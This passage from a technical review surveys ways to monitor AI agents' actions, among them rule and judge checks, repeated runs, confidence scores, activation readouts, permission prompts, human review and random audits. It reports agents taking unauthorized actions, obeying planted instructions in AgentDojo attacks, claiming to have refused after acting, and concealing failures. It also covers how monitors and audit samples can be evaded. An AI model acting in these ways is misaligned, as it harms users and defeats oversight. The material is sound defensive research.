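A judge can even miss a fact that a few lines of code could check, such as whether an agent made any call that changes data. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also tested judges on AppWorld, where completing a task may require the agent to change a database. The judges tended to take a long series of tool calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls changed anything. Reminding GPT-4o that calls that change nothing cannot complete a task that requires a change raised its AUROC only from 0.394 to 0.537.

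Judges are more useful for conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether a code matches the test a doctor ordered or whether a report supports a statement. In the radiology study, the rules ran first and the judge checked only the actions that passed. This order saves model calls, but the judge's unnecessary blocks add to those from the rules.

Some rules need both a model and code, such as the rule against refunds when several orders fit the request and the customer has not confirmed one. A model can read "the pair I have to charge every night" and report how many of the customer's orders fit. Code can then block the refund if the number is greater than one and the customer has not confirmed an order. If the model miscounts the orders, the code will still apply the rule exactly, but to the wrong number.

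### Who decides what code can settle

A condition is decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts, and otherwise it requires judgment. A designer with a short policy can sort its conditions into these two groups by hand. A bank's agent may have to follow thousands of rules that outsiders wrote, so having a language model sort their conditions would be convenient. Rhodes tested whether models can do this.

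A model can make two kinds of mistake when it assigns conditions to code or to a judge. If it gives code a condition that requires judgment, the code may certify that an agent complied with a rule when nobody has assessed whether it did, and the result looks like any other pass. If it gives a judge a condition that code could decide, the operator pays for a model call where a simple comparison would do, but this mistake is easier to notice.

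Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B labeled 832 conditions as decidable or requiring judgment. Some came from benchmarks with clear answers. Others came from the EU's AI Act, from guidance by FINRA, which regulates American brokers, and from the rules of a deployed credit agent.

Rhodes measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

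κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

For example, GPT-4o labeled 41 of the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA decidable, and Llama labeled 145 decidable. Both labeled 39 conditions decidable and 84 as requiring judgment, so they agreed on 123, and p_o is 123/231, or 0.532. By chance, both would label (41/231) × (145/231) = 0.111 of the conditions "decidable" and (190/231) × (86/231) = 0.306 "judgment". The sum of the unrounded values, p_e, is 0.418, and kappa is 0.20.

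Kappa for each pair of models was between 0.92 and 0.99 on the clear cases, but between 0.20 and 0.50 on the regulatory text. A low kappa can reflect a consistent difference in standards rather than random labeling. GPT-4o called only 41 conditions decidable and Llama called 145, so they could have given the same label to at most 127 conditions, and they did so for 123. Nearly all of their disagreement comes from GPT-4o's stricter standard for what code can settle.

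The strictest model on one set of rules was the least strict on another, so strictness on one set is not a reliable reason to choose a model. The table gives each model's mistakes according to Rhodes's reference labels.

| Model | Regulatory text: judgment conditions assigned to code | Regulatory text: decidable conditions assigned to a judge | Credit agent's rules: judgment conditions assigned to code |
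|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |

For the credit agent's rules, all four models leaned toward claiming that code would suffice. Rhodes attributes this to how such rules are worded. One rule forbids the agent from setting the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. Somebody has to read the conversation to decide whether the customer gave explicit consent, but the field's name makes the condition look like a simple lookup. The agent also writes the field itself, so looking up its value only shows what the agent claimed.

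The credit agent's rules contain just 24 judgment conditions. Rhodes counted 20 of these as judgment even though they come from rules that the company grades with both code and judgment. On the other four alone, GPT-4o still made the most mistakes of this kind and Opus the fewest, but four cases are too few to estimate a precise rate. The models are also old. A later test added a small reasoning model, which assigned 92% of the judgment conditions to code, but this is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

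More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure and worked examples, they disagreed on 34% of the AI Act conditions, down from 65%. But on the 71 regulatory conditions where the new instructions produced agreement, the models were right only 57.7% of the time. Labeling every one of those conditions decidable would have been right 74.6% of the time. Disagreement on the credit agent's rules did not change.

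### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes proposes a procedure called COVER, which uses the models' labels only to suggest candidates. It begins with the conditions that all four models call decidable. A model then writes a check for each condition, and the check must pass four tests before it can replace a judge:

- It must break the condition into specific facts, not hand the whole question back to a model.
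- It must read fields that the agent cannot write.
- Its verdict must change for at least one change in those facts.
- Its verdict must stay the same when a program rewords the record without changing its meaning.

Any condition whose check fails goes to a judge. The consent rule fails the second test because the agent writes the consent field.

Rhodes first tried a simpler test that compared each check's verdicts with those of a reference judge. The test showed how well the check reproduced the judge's verdicts, but not whether the condition was decidable. A judge that always misreads a condition in the same way is easy to reproduce, and it may share that misreading with the models that nominated the condition.

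Requiring all four models to agree is safe on the regulatory text but leaves most conditions to judges. This requirement selected 33 of the 231 conditions, and 32 of those (97.0%) were decidable according to the reference labels. Those 32 were only 20.9% of the decidable conditions, so judges would still handle the other 121 that code could have settled.

On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistake, unanimous agreement selected 41 of 73 conditions, 7 of which required judgment. The tests of the written checks rejected five of those seven. Overall, the tests admitted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Precision was 85.0%, compared with 82.9% for agreement alone, but the number of decidable conditions that code would handle fell from 34 to 17 out of 49. The procedure did not meet Rhodes's own standard, which was to beat the precision of agreement alone at similar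 coverage.

A check can also pass all four tests and still cover only part of a condition. One of the credit agent's obligations had three clauses, but its check tested only one, so an agent could violate either of the other two and still pass the check. To find such gaps, somebody has to compare the check with the meaning of the rule, and that comparison also takes judgment.

A language model assigned the reference labels for the regulatory text, so precision figures such as the 97.0% measure agreement with another model, which may make some of the same mistakes. On artificial conditions with known correct labels, unanimous agreement was 99.2% precise, but those conditions were easier.

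Rhodes also had one person sort 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement among the models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48. All of them leaned toward sending decidable rules to a judge, whereas on the separate conditions two had leaned that way and two the other way. The person had classed only 20 of the 53 rules as decidable, and Rhodes suggests that whole rules seldom reduce to a fixed procedure. So how a designer splits a rule into conditions can affect which mistakes a model makes when it sorts them.

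## Disagreement, confidence and signals inside the model

Rules and model judges compare an action with something on record, such as a price, a policy or the customer's words. When the record fits more than one action, a monitor can still look for signs that the agent's choice was doubtful. It can rerun the agent to see whether the choice changes, measure how confident the agent is, or read the activity inside the model as the agent chooses.

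Suppose a shop runs its support agent four times on the request "please refund the headphones". Two runs propose refunding the wired pair and two propose refunding the wireless pair. Neither refund breaks a rule, but the split suggests that the request is ambiguous. It doesn't show which pair the customer meant. If all four runs propose refunding the wired pair, comparing them reveals no doubt, even if the customer meant the wireless pair.

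### Running the same agent again

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four agents ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from several documents. When an agent's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, its answers were right 82% to 87% of the time. With four or more sequences, they were right 41% to 65% of the time. Part of this gap exists because hard questions cause both varied behavior and wrong answers. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained significant for three agents but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

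Mehta then used the variation to flag questions where the agent's most common answer was likely to be wrong. The false-alarm rates below are approximations calculated from Mehta's other figures.

| Agent | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.4% | 8% | 72.1% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0% | 17% | 44.9% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | 56.4% | 25% | 35.5% | 0.688 |
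| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 40% | 23.9% | 0.619 |

These figures use the measure of variation that worked best for each agent, so they would probably be somewhat worse on new questions. The signal was weakest for Claude, the most accurate and most consistent of the four. The runs behaved consistently in 61% of Claude's errors, compared with 25% of Llama's. But about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard questions were right and just worded differently from the answer key.

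Taking a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 points, since a vote cannot correct an answer that most runs get wrong. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for every agent except Gemini. The other three agents were right on 87% to 88% of the questions they answered, but left 38% to 46% of all questions unanswered.

Mehta's agents only searched and answered, so one run could not affect the next. A support agent that ran four times on a live database might refund the same headphones four times. The shop would have to compare the proposed calls before any of them ran, or run the agent on a copy of the database.

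Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested repeated runs on agents that change records. They had five models do tasks from BFCL and τ²-bench, and compared one main run of each task with three more. One of their measures divides the number of action types that two runs share by the number that appear in either. If an agent looks up an order, issues a refund and replies in one run, but only looks up the order and replies in another, the score is 2/3.

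This measure leaves out the arguments of each call. A run that refunds the wired pair and a run that refunds the wireless pair use the same tools, so they score 1, as two identical runs would. Bouchard and Chauhan also had a language model read both transcripts, including the arguments, and decide whether the runs reached the same outcome. For Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, these verdicts predicted success with an AUROC of 0.868, although only 13 of its 50 runs failed. For gpt-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, the AUROC was 0.342, worse than chance. That agent succeeded on only 11% of the tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other, and those may well reach the same outcome.

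Sampling only the agent's next action several times, with the conversation held fixed, would take less compute. With gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, this gave an AUROC of at most 0.588.

### Comparing agents while they work

A system can also compare several agents before they finish. In *ExComm* (2026), each agent keeps a written record of the facts it has established, and a separate module looks for contradictions between the records. To see how many errors this could expose, the researchers ran four copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite that could not communicate. The tasks came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search. Language models with access to reference solutions identified each agent's factual errors and checked what the other three agents had written by the same step.

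| Other agents' records at that step | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| At least one makes a different claim (conflicting) | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| All make the same error (common) | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| None mentions the fact (neutral) | 22.9% | 19.4% |

An error counts as conflicting if a single agent disagrees, even if the other two repeat the error or the dissenting claim is also wrong. Roughly 70% is therefore the largest share of errors that comparing the agents' claims could have exposed at that step, not the recall of a working monitor.

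When two agents give different values for one fact, at least one of them is wrong. Actions are different, because two agents may book different flights that both suit the customer. A monitor that flags every difference between proposed actions will therefore raise some false alarms even if every agent is right.

A conflict also has to be resolved. In one example, two agents looked for the largest two-digit number divisible by both 6 and 8. One found 96 and the other 72, and the module ran a short program to show that 96 was right. A program could not similarly determine which headphones a customer meant.

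With Gemini, the full system raised the share of errors that agents corrected before finishing from 18.5% to 38.7%. On the 2024 AIME problems, finding and resolving conflicts raised this share only from 32.6% to 33.6%. The share reached 50.6% when the system also directed agents with similar plans to try different approaches.

### Errors that agents share

Comparing agents' actions cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose agents A and B handle the same 1,000 requests and each gets 100 wrong. If B makes exactly the same mistake as A on 50 requests, comparing the two can reveal at most the other 50 of A's errors, a recall of at most 50%.

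B also makes 50 errors that A does not make. If these fall on requests that A handled correctly, the comparison flags 100 requests, and A is wrong on only half of them. The agents agree on the other 900 requests, and both are wrong on 50 of those. If their errors were independent, B would be wrong on only about 10 of the requests that A got wrong, and comparison could expose at least 90 of A's errors.

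The limit depends on two quantities:

share of A's errors that B repeats = P(B errs | A errs) × P(same error | both err).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, models that guessed at random would agree a third of the time. Actual models agreed substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so replacing both agents with more accurate ones may increase the proportion of their remaining errors that they share.

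In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If model B missed 60% of the questions that model A missed, it would repeat about 52% of A's errors (0.60 × 0.87). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Nearly every wrong answer therefore conflicted with a correct answer from another model, but the majority often outvoted the model that was right.

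Published figures for shared errors can have different denominators. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes all pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For A and B above, that share is 50 out of 150, or 33%, although B repeats 50% of A's errors.

Using a different model for the second opinion helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors in small models' numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two estimates from the same model and 0.59 for estimates from different models. The correlation can be higher between different large models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors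 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

All these figures come from models answering questions, so they don't measure how often agents take the same wrong action. The refund is a difficult case for comparison because only one wrong order fits the request, so two agents that both choose wrongly between the two pairs must make the same error. Agents that share a habit, such as choosing the first matching order in a list, will agree every time.

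### Confidence in a choice

A single run also provides information about the model's confidence. A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. In a refund call, the required format largely determines most tokens, while the order number shows which order the model chose. Suppose the model gives 19 of the call's 20 tokens a probability of 0.99 but gives the token that identifies the wired pair only 0.55. The geometric mean of the 20 probabilities, a common measure of confidence, is 0.96, which barely reflects the doubt about the order.

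Reasoning can also hide uncertainty. If the model has just written "the customer means the wired pair", it will probably give the wired pair's order number a probability close to 1, because that sentence has settled the choice.

A monitor can instead ask the model how likely its action is to be right. Such a confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the actions with a score of 0.8 are right. Researchers often group actions with similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error:

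ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in group b − mean confidence in group b|,

where n_b is the number of actions in group b and n is the total. If an agent gives 100 refunds a confidence of 0.9 and 60 are right, the ECE is 0.30. If it gives all of them 0.6, the ECE is zero, but the score still can't tell the right refunds from the wrong ones. A useful monitor therefore needs a good AUROC as well as good calibration.

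Bouchard and Chauhan tested both kinds of confidence on their agents' runs. Results for token probabilities depended heavily on how they combined the steps of a run. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging one token-based score over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using only the first step gave 0.228. Of 240 combinations of score, model and task set, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, though many of these could be due to chance.

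Asking the model whether its run had succeeded worked better on BFCL than on the airline tasks. The probability that the model gave to the answer "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Calibration errors for this kind of self-assessment ranged from 0.050 to 0.560.

Low confidence can also point reviewers to the wrong runs. On telecom tasks, setting aside the runs where gpt-4o-mini was least confident, by one token-based score, left a lower success rate among the rest than setting runs aside at random. The same score helped on retail tasks, so operators would have to test a score on their own tasks before relying on it. All these scores come from finished runs, so they also don't show how well a gate could use confidence to stop an action.

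Mehta found that agents' stated confidence was close to useless for detecting wrong answers, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Disagreement between runs was a better signal, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 on the same questions, and adding stated confidence to it did not improve detection.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, tend to make agents overconfident, while tools for verification, such as a code interpreter, ground their reasoning. An order lookup may also make an agent overconfident, because it returns a real headphones order that makes refunding the wired pair look well supported. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that an agent can be overconfident about whether to call a tool and underconfident about its final answer, or the reverse. One correction cannot fix both errors, so each decision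 needs its own confidence threshold.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Fayyazi and colleagues used them to predict unauthorized actions on CAPE-Bench, the matched tasks described earlier. Their linear readout multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds the results to a constant b:

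score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The final score averages several such readouts from different depths in the model. Each readout uses the activations from after the agent has reasoned about a step, just before it writes the tool call.

The researchers trained the readout on violations and two kinds of permitted action: other actions in the same tasks, and the same critical action in the version where it was authorized. Without the authorized critical actions, the readout could have scored well just by detecting risky kinds of action, such as stopping a cluster. The researchers set the threshold so that the readout flagged 10% of the authorized critical actions in the development tasks.

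In new scenarios with four open-weight models, the readout had an AUROC of 0.941 across 43,210 actions, including 3,079 violations. Depending on the model, it flagged 84% to 98% of the violations and 7% to 14% of the authorized critical actions. If 5% of critical actions were unauthorized and a gate had 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, about 32% of the actions it flagged would be unauthorized.

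The table compares the readout's AUROCs with those of two monitors that read text. One was a classifier trained on the words the agent had read and written. The other was a language model, not trained on these tasks, that read the history and the agent's reasoning.

| Comparison | Readout | Text classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact appears | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
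| Before the action: violations against agents' other actions | 0.985 | 0.916 | 0.928 |
| Before the action: violations against the same action when authorized | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| Before the action: violations against both kinds | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 |

Both text monitors were better than the readout at distinguishing a violation from the same action when it was authorized, probably because the text states whether the agent has permission. The text classifier also did better two actions before the violation, with an AUROC of 0.714 compared with 0.660. The language model scored only a sample of the actions, and on that sample it beat the readout in the overall comparison by 0.022 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.047).

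The readout's main advantage before an action is its speed, because a gate based on the language-model monitor prevented about as many violations at the same false-alarm rate. Checking an action with the readout took less than a tenth of a second, while a call to the monitor took about 33 seconds.

When the readout flagged an action, the researchers had the agent rewrite the step while they shifted its activations away from those associated with violations. Doing this once per run often only postponed the violation. With Gemma-4, 70% of the violations initially prevented this way happened later in the run. Checking every action reduced the share of runs with a violation from 68% to 15% for Gemma-4, but only from 77% to 63% for gpt-oss.

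### Mistakes that the agent believes are right

Fayyazi and colleagues interpret the readout as detecting the agent's belief that an action is unauthorized. As evidence, they trained the readout on seven of the benchmark's eight families of tasks and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each family. Its AUROC for distinguishing violations from the same actions when authorized was 0.81, compared with 0.90 after training on all eight. The largest drop, from 0.97 to 0.64, was on rules about costs and service levels, which set budgets and limits instead of granting permissions.

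The readout failed when an agent mistook a forbidden action for an authorized one. In AgentDojo attacks, planted instructions signed in the user's name led agents to act for an attacker. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary actions, the readout flagged only 7% of the actions gpt-oss took on these instructions. After retraining on 29 AgentDojo tasks, it flagged 89%. The activations contained a useful signal, but the readout needed labeled examples of this kind of attack to find it.

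Retraining did not help with a different kind of mistake. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, gpt-oss broke the policy mostly because it hadn't checked what was allowed. In two-thirds of its forbidden cancellations, it had never looked up the booking. In 120 pairs of runs, violations occurred in 17 runs without the readout's gate and 18 with it.

The researchers also gave three models the history of another agent's run, up to the point where that agent had broken the policy. gpt-oss chose to continue the violation in 40% of 99 cases and Gemma-4 in 15%. A readout retrained on such cases could not pick out the violations. When the history also included an explicit answer that the action was not allowed, the three models went ahead in 1 of 297 cases.

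An agent that wrongly takes "the headphones" to mean the wired pair believes that it is refunding what the customer asked for. The readout is meant to detect a belief that the refund is unauthorized, which this agent does not have. Given the same message and orders, its activations would be the same if the customer did mean the wired pair. A readout might be able to detect that the agent has recognized that two orders match the request, though these experiments did not test this. Such a readout would flag correct refunds as well as wrong ones, but the agent should ask the customer in both cases.

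## Asking the user, human review and random audits

All the methods so far work from what the software has recorded or computed, but a person can supply facts that the record lacks. The customer who wrote "please refund the headphones" knows which pair she meant, so she can recognize a refund of the wired pair as wrong once she sees which order was refunded. An auditor at the shop doesn't know but can phone her or check which pair arrived at the warehouse. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a human reader was the best detector of silent failures.

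A supervisor who sees only the agent's own summary has neither advantage. If the summary is "I have refunded your headphones", the supervisor has no more information than the reply-only judge in Mohammadi's experiment, so the same limit applies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026) argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. They add that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures.

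### Asking before acting

An agent can find out which order the customer means before it issues the refund by asking, "Do you mean the wired pair for $60 or the wireless pair for $140?" The agent has to state the difference between the orders, because a customer who meant either pair would say yes to "Shall I refund your headphones?"

Agents often fail to ask. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a copy with a single change to the request, the tools or the data, which means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In one copy, for example, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

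An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first version and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the task passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. In about half the pairs, the task is to change something, and a program checks whether the agent made the change. A model judge also reads every final reply to see whether the agent refused or asked the user.

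The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. A model that succeeded on one version of a pair was no more likely to succeed on the other, so improving task performance may not improve judgment about when to stop.

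The category closest to the headphones request, ambiguous actions, was harder than most, with an average score of about 39%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only a third of the pairs. Each category has 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each pair once, so the scores of single models are rough.

Agents went ahead without objection in 19.7% of the runs where they should have held back. In another 17.8%, they withheld the action but did not refuse or ask, so the user might not know that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have refused. On one task, seven models canceled a flight, losing the user's original seat, before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

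These rates don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because half the tasks were designed to require restraint. The study also predates newer models such as Claude Opus 5. It counts a refusal and a question as equally good, although the shop would learn which pair to refund only if the agent asked.

An agent also can't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't recognized. The rule described earlier, which blocks an unconfirmed refund when several orders fit the request, can make the agent ask.

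### Approving single actions

Many agents pause before an action and ask the user to allow or deny it. This can catch the wrong refund if the customer reads the prompt "refund $60 for the wired headphones". A shop employee reading the same prompt doesn't know which pair the customer meant. If the prompt is only "refund order 1182", it might not help the customer either.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran without individual approval, in some cases because the user had switched off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the action would do. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows any code in the script to run.

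According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Users could approve that many without being careless, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, in one permission prompt per session, replaced the displayed command with a clearly dangerous one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

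Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised recall to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. The test also contained only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. More importantly, the classifier could identify these commands as dangerous without information about what the tester wanted. The test doesn't cover choices like the headphones refund, where the user has information that the classifier lacks.

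*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approvals in which the right decision depended on what the user had asked for. People who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading bank transactions to help budget for a trip. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny each action allowed 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the task (40.3%) and about 94% of the necessary ones. They were about 54 percentage points more likely to deny an action that went beyond the task than a necessary one, which is much better than chance.

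Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A user who likes an action they didn't request can approve it and so make it part of the request. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling. The study can't fully separate deliberate approvals from inattentive ones, and participants were role-playing, with none of their own money or privacy at stake.

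Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When a rule required their approval for an action beyond the task, they gave it in 133 of 199 cases (66.8%). Overall, this group blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that reviewed each action individually. Some members of the rule-setting group joined in a later round without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

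Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. A history of approvals is therefore weak evidence of what users want, and a system that learns permissions from it may learn users' habits rather than their preferences. But fewer approvals do not always mean less supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let more actions run automatically but interrupt agents more often.

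### Measuring reviewers with known errors

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with a reviewer who recognizes a dangerous action with probability

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. When all 125 actions in the test went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% went to the reviewer, 42% got through, counting those that skipped review.

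No people took part, and Turan notes that the result follows from the assumed curve. The curve also overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, since Anthropic's testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

A company can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch instead of assuming a curve. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes inserting known errors among the actions awaiting approval and tracking how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. A company can also test reviewers on past cases. Someone with plenty of time first works out the right answer to each case, and the company then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

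Suppose a shop inserts 20 wrong refunds and its reviewers catch 16, a recall of 80%. If they also find 40 real errors in the same period, the shop can estimate that there were 40 / 0.8 = 50 real errors in total. With only 20 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 56% to 94%, so the total could plausibly be from about 42 to 71. The estimate assumes that the real errors are as easy to catch as the inserted ones.

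That assumption often fails for errors like the wrong headphones. The shop can easily insert a $160 refund on a $140 order, but to insert a refund for the wrong pair, it needs a past case in which the customer later said which pair she meant. If reviewers catch the overpayments but miss these cases, they probably need more information or permission to contact customers.

Reviewers can also lose the skills they need. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who mostly watch automated systems get less practice at the judgments they must make when the systems fail. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, partly to maintain those skills.

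### How much a random audit finds

An audit examines a small number of actions more thoroughly, usually after they have run. An auditor can spend half an hour on one refund and phone the customer, which would be impractical to do for every refund. But the auditor can find errors only in the actions selected for the audit.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrong, so that about five errors are likely. The shop audits a random 5%, or 50 actions, and the auditor recognizes every error. The chance that all 50 are correct is 0.995⁵⁰, so the chance of finding at least one error is

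1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 22%.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the shop needs enough audits, n, that 0.995ⁿ is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is 598, about 60% of all the actions. If the auditor recognizes only half of the errors, 0.995 becomes 0.9975, and even auditing every action gives less than a 95% chance.

| Actions audited out of 1,000 | Chance of finding an error, all recognized | Chance of finding an error, half recognized |
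|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 12% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% |
| 300 | 78% | 53% |
| 598 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 92% |

An audit that finds no errors therefore provides little evidence about rare ones. If all 50 audited actions are correct, the shop can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5.8%. Small audits are better at detecting common errors. If 10% of actions were wrong, an audit of 50 would find at least one error more than 99% of the time.

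The calculation changes if errors share a cause. Suppose a faulty update causes 100 wrong refunds in one batch of 1,000, and the other 19 batches have no errors. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but a 5% audit of the faulty batch will almost certainly find an error. The auditor can then search the log for other refunds affected by the same fault.

### Auditing where confidence is low

A shop can find more errors with the same number of audits if it knows where errors are more likely. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines a confidence score with random audits. Its algorithm audits every decision whose score falls below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. The user chooses a target α, the share of errors that may go unaudited.

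The algorithm starts with an arbitrary threshold and adjusts it whenever an audit finds an error:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (1 − π − α) / π.

Here η sets the size of the adjustments, and π is the probability that the algorithm would audit that decision. π is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, each error found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.001, and each error found by a spot check raises it by 0.17.

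The large increase makes up for the errors that spot checks miss. At a spot-check rate of 5%, each error found above the threshold represents about 20 errors there, 19 of which escape. The threshold stops drifting when audits find 170 errors below it for every one found above it. Adding the 170 errors below the threshold to the 20 above it gives 190, of which 19 escape, matching the target of 10%.

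Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / N,

where N is the expected number of errors and the share is the expected number of escaped errors divided by N. The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, because the spot checks reveal errors that received high scores. But it requires many errors. With the values above, the bound is 120/N, so the shop would need 12,000 errors to be sure of coming within one percentage point of the target. At an error rate of 0.5%, that takes 2.4 million actions. For a run of 1,000 actions with five expected errors, the guarantee is empty. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors, which instead limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions.

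The better the score, the less the shop has to audit. If the score is no better than random, the shop has to audit about 90% of decisions to miss only 10% of the errors. The score is no better than random among refunds where two orders fit the request and nothing on record favors either.

In tests on screening chatbot replies, annotating interviews and labeling data, the share of errors that went undetected was mostly close to the target, and the method needed less auditing than random selection. But none of these tests involved agents' actions, and errors in the screening tests were common, at 21% to 30% of decisions.

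The proof also assumes that the auditor is always right. If auditors recognize only 80% of the wrong refunds they examine, the algorithm controls only the errors they would recognize. With a 10% target, the shop would catch about 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of all errors instead of 90%.

### Who should draw the sample

An audit sample should be random, but an agent asked to choose it may not choose randomly. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. When the requests had no identifiers, the models chose none in 384 answers.

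Given 1,008 requests with ordinary random identifiers, Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose none, Claude Sonnet 5 chose two and GPT-6 Luna chose four. GPT-6 Sol chose nine, close to the target, but its choices were predictable. An identifier is a long number, and Sol chose five of the six requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. On a new set of 1,008, it chose 17 of the 18 requests in that range and none of the other 990.

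Anyone who knew Sol's rule and could choose a request's identifier could keep that request out of the audit, but a manager who checked only the rate would see little wrong. Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other field made matters worse, because they then chose no requests at all.

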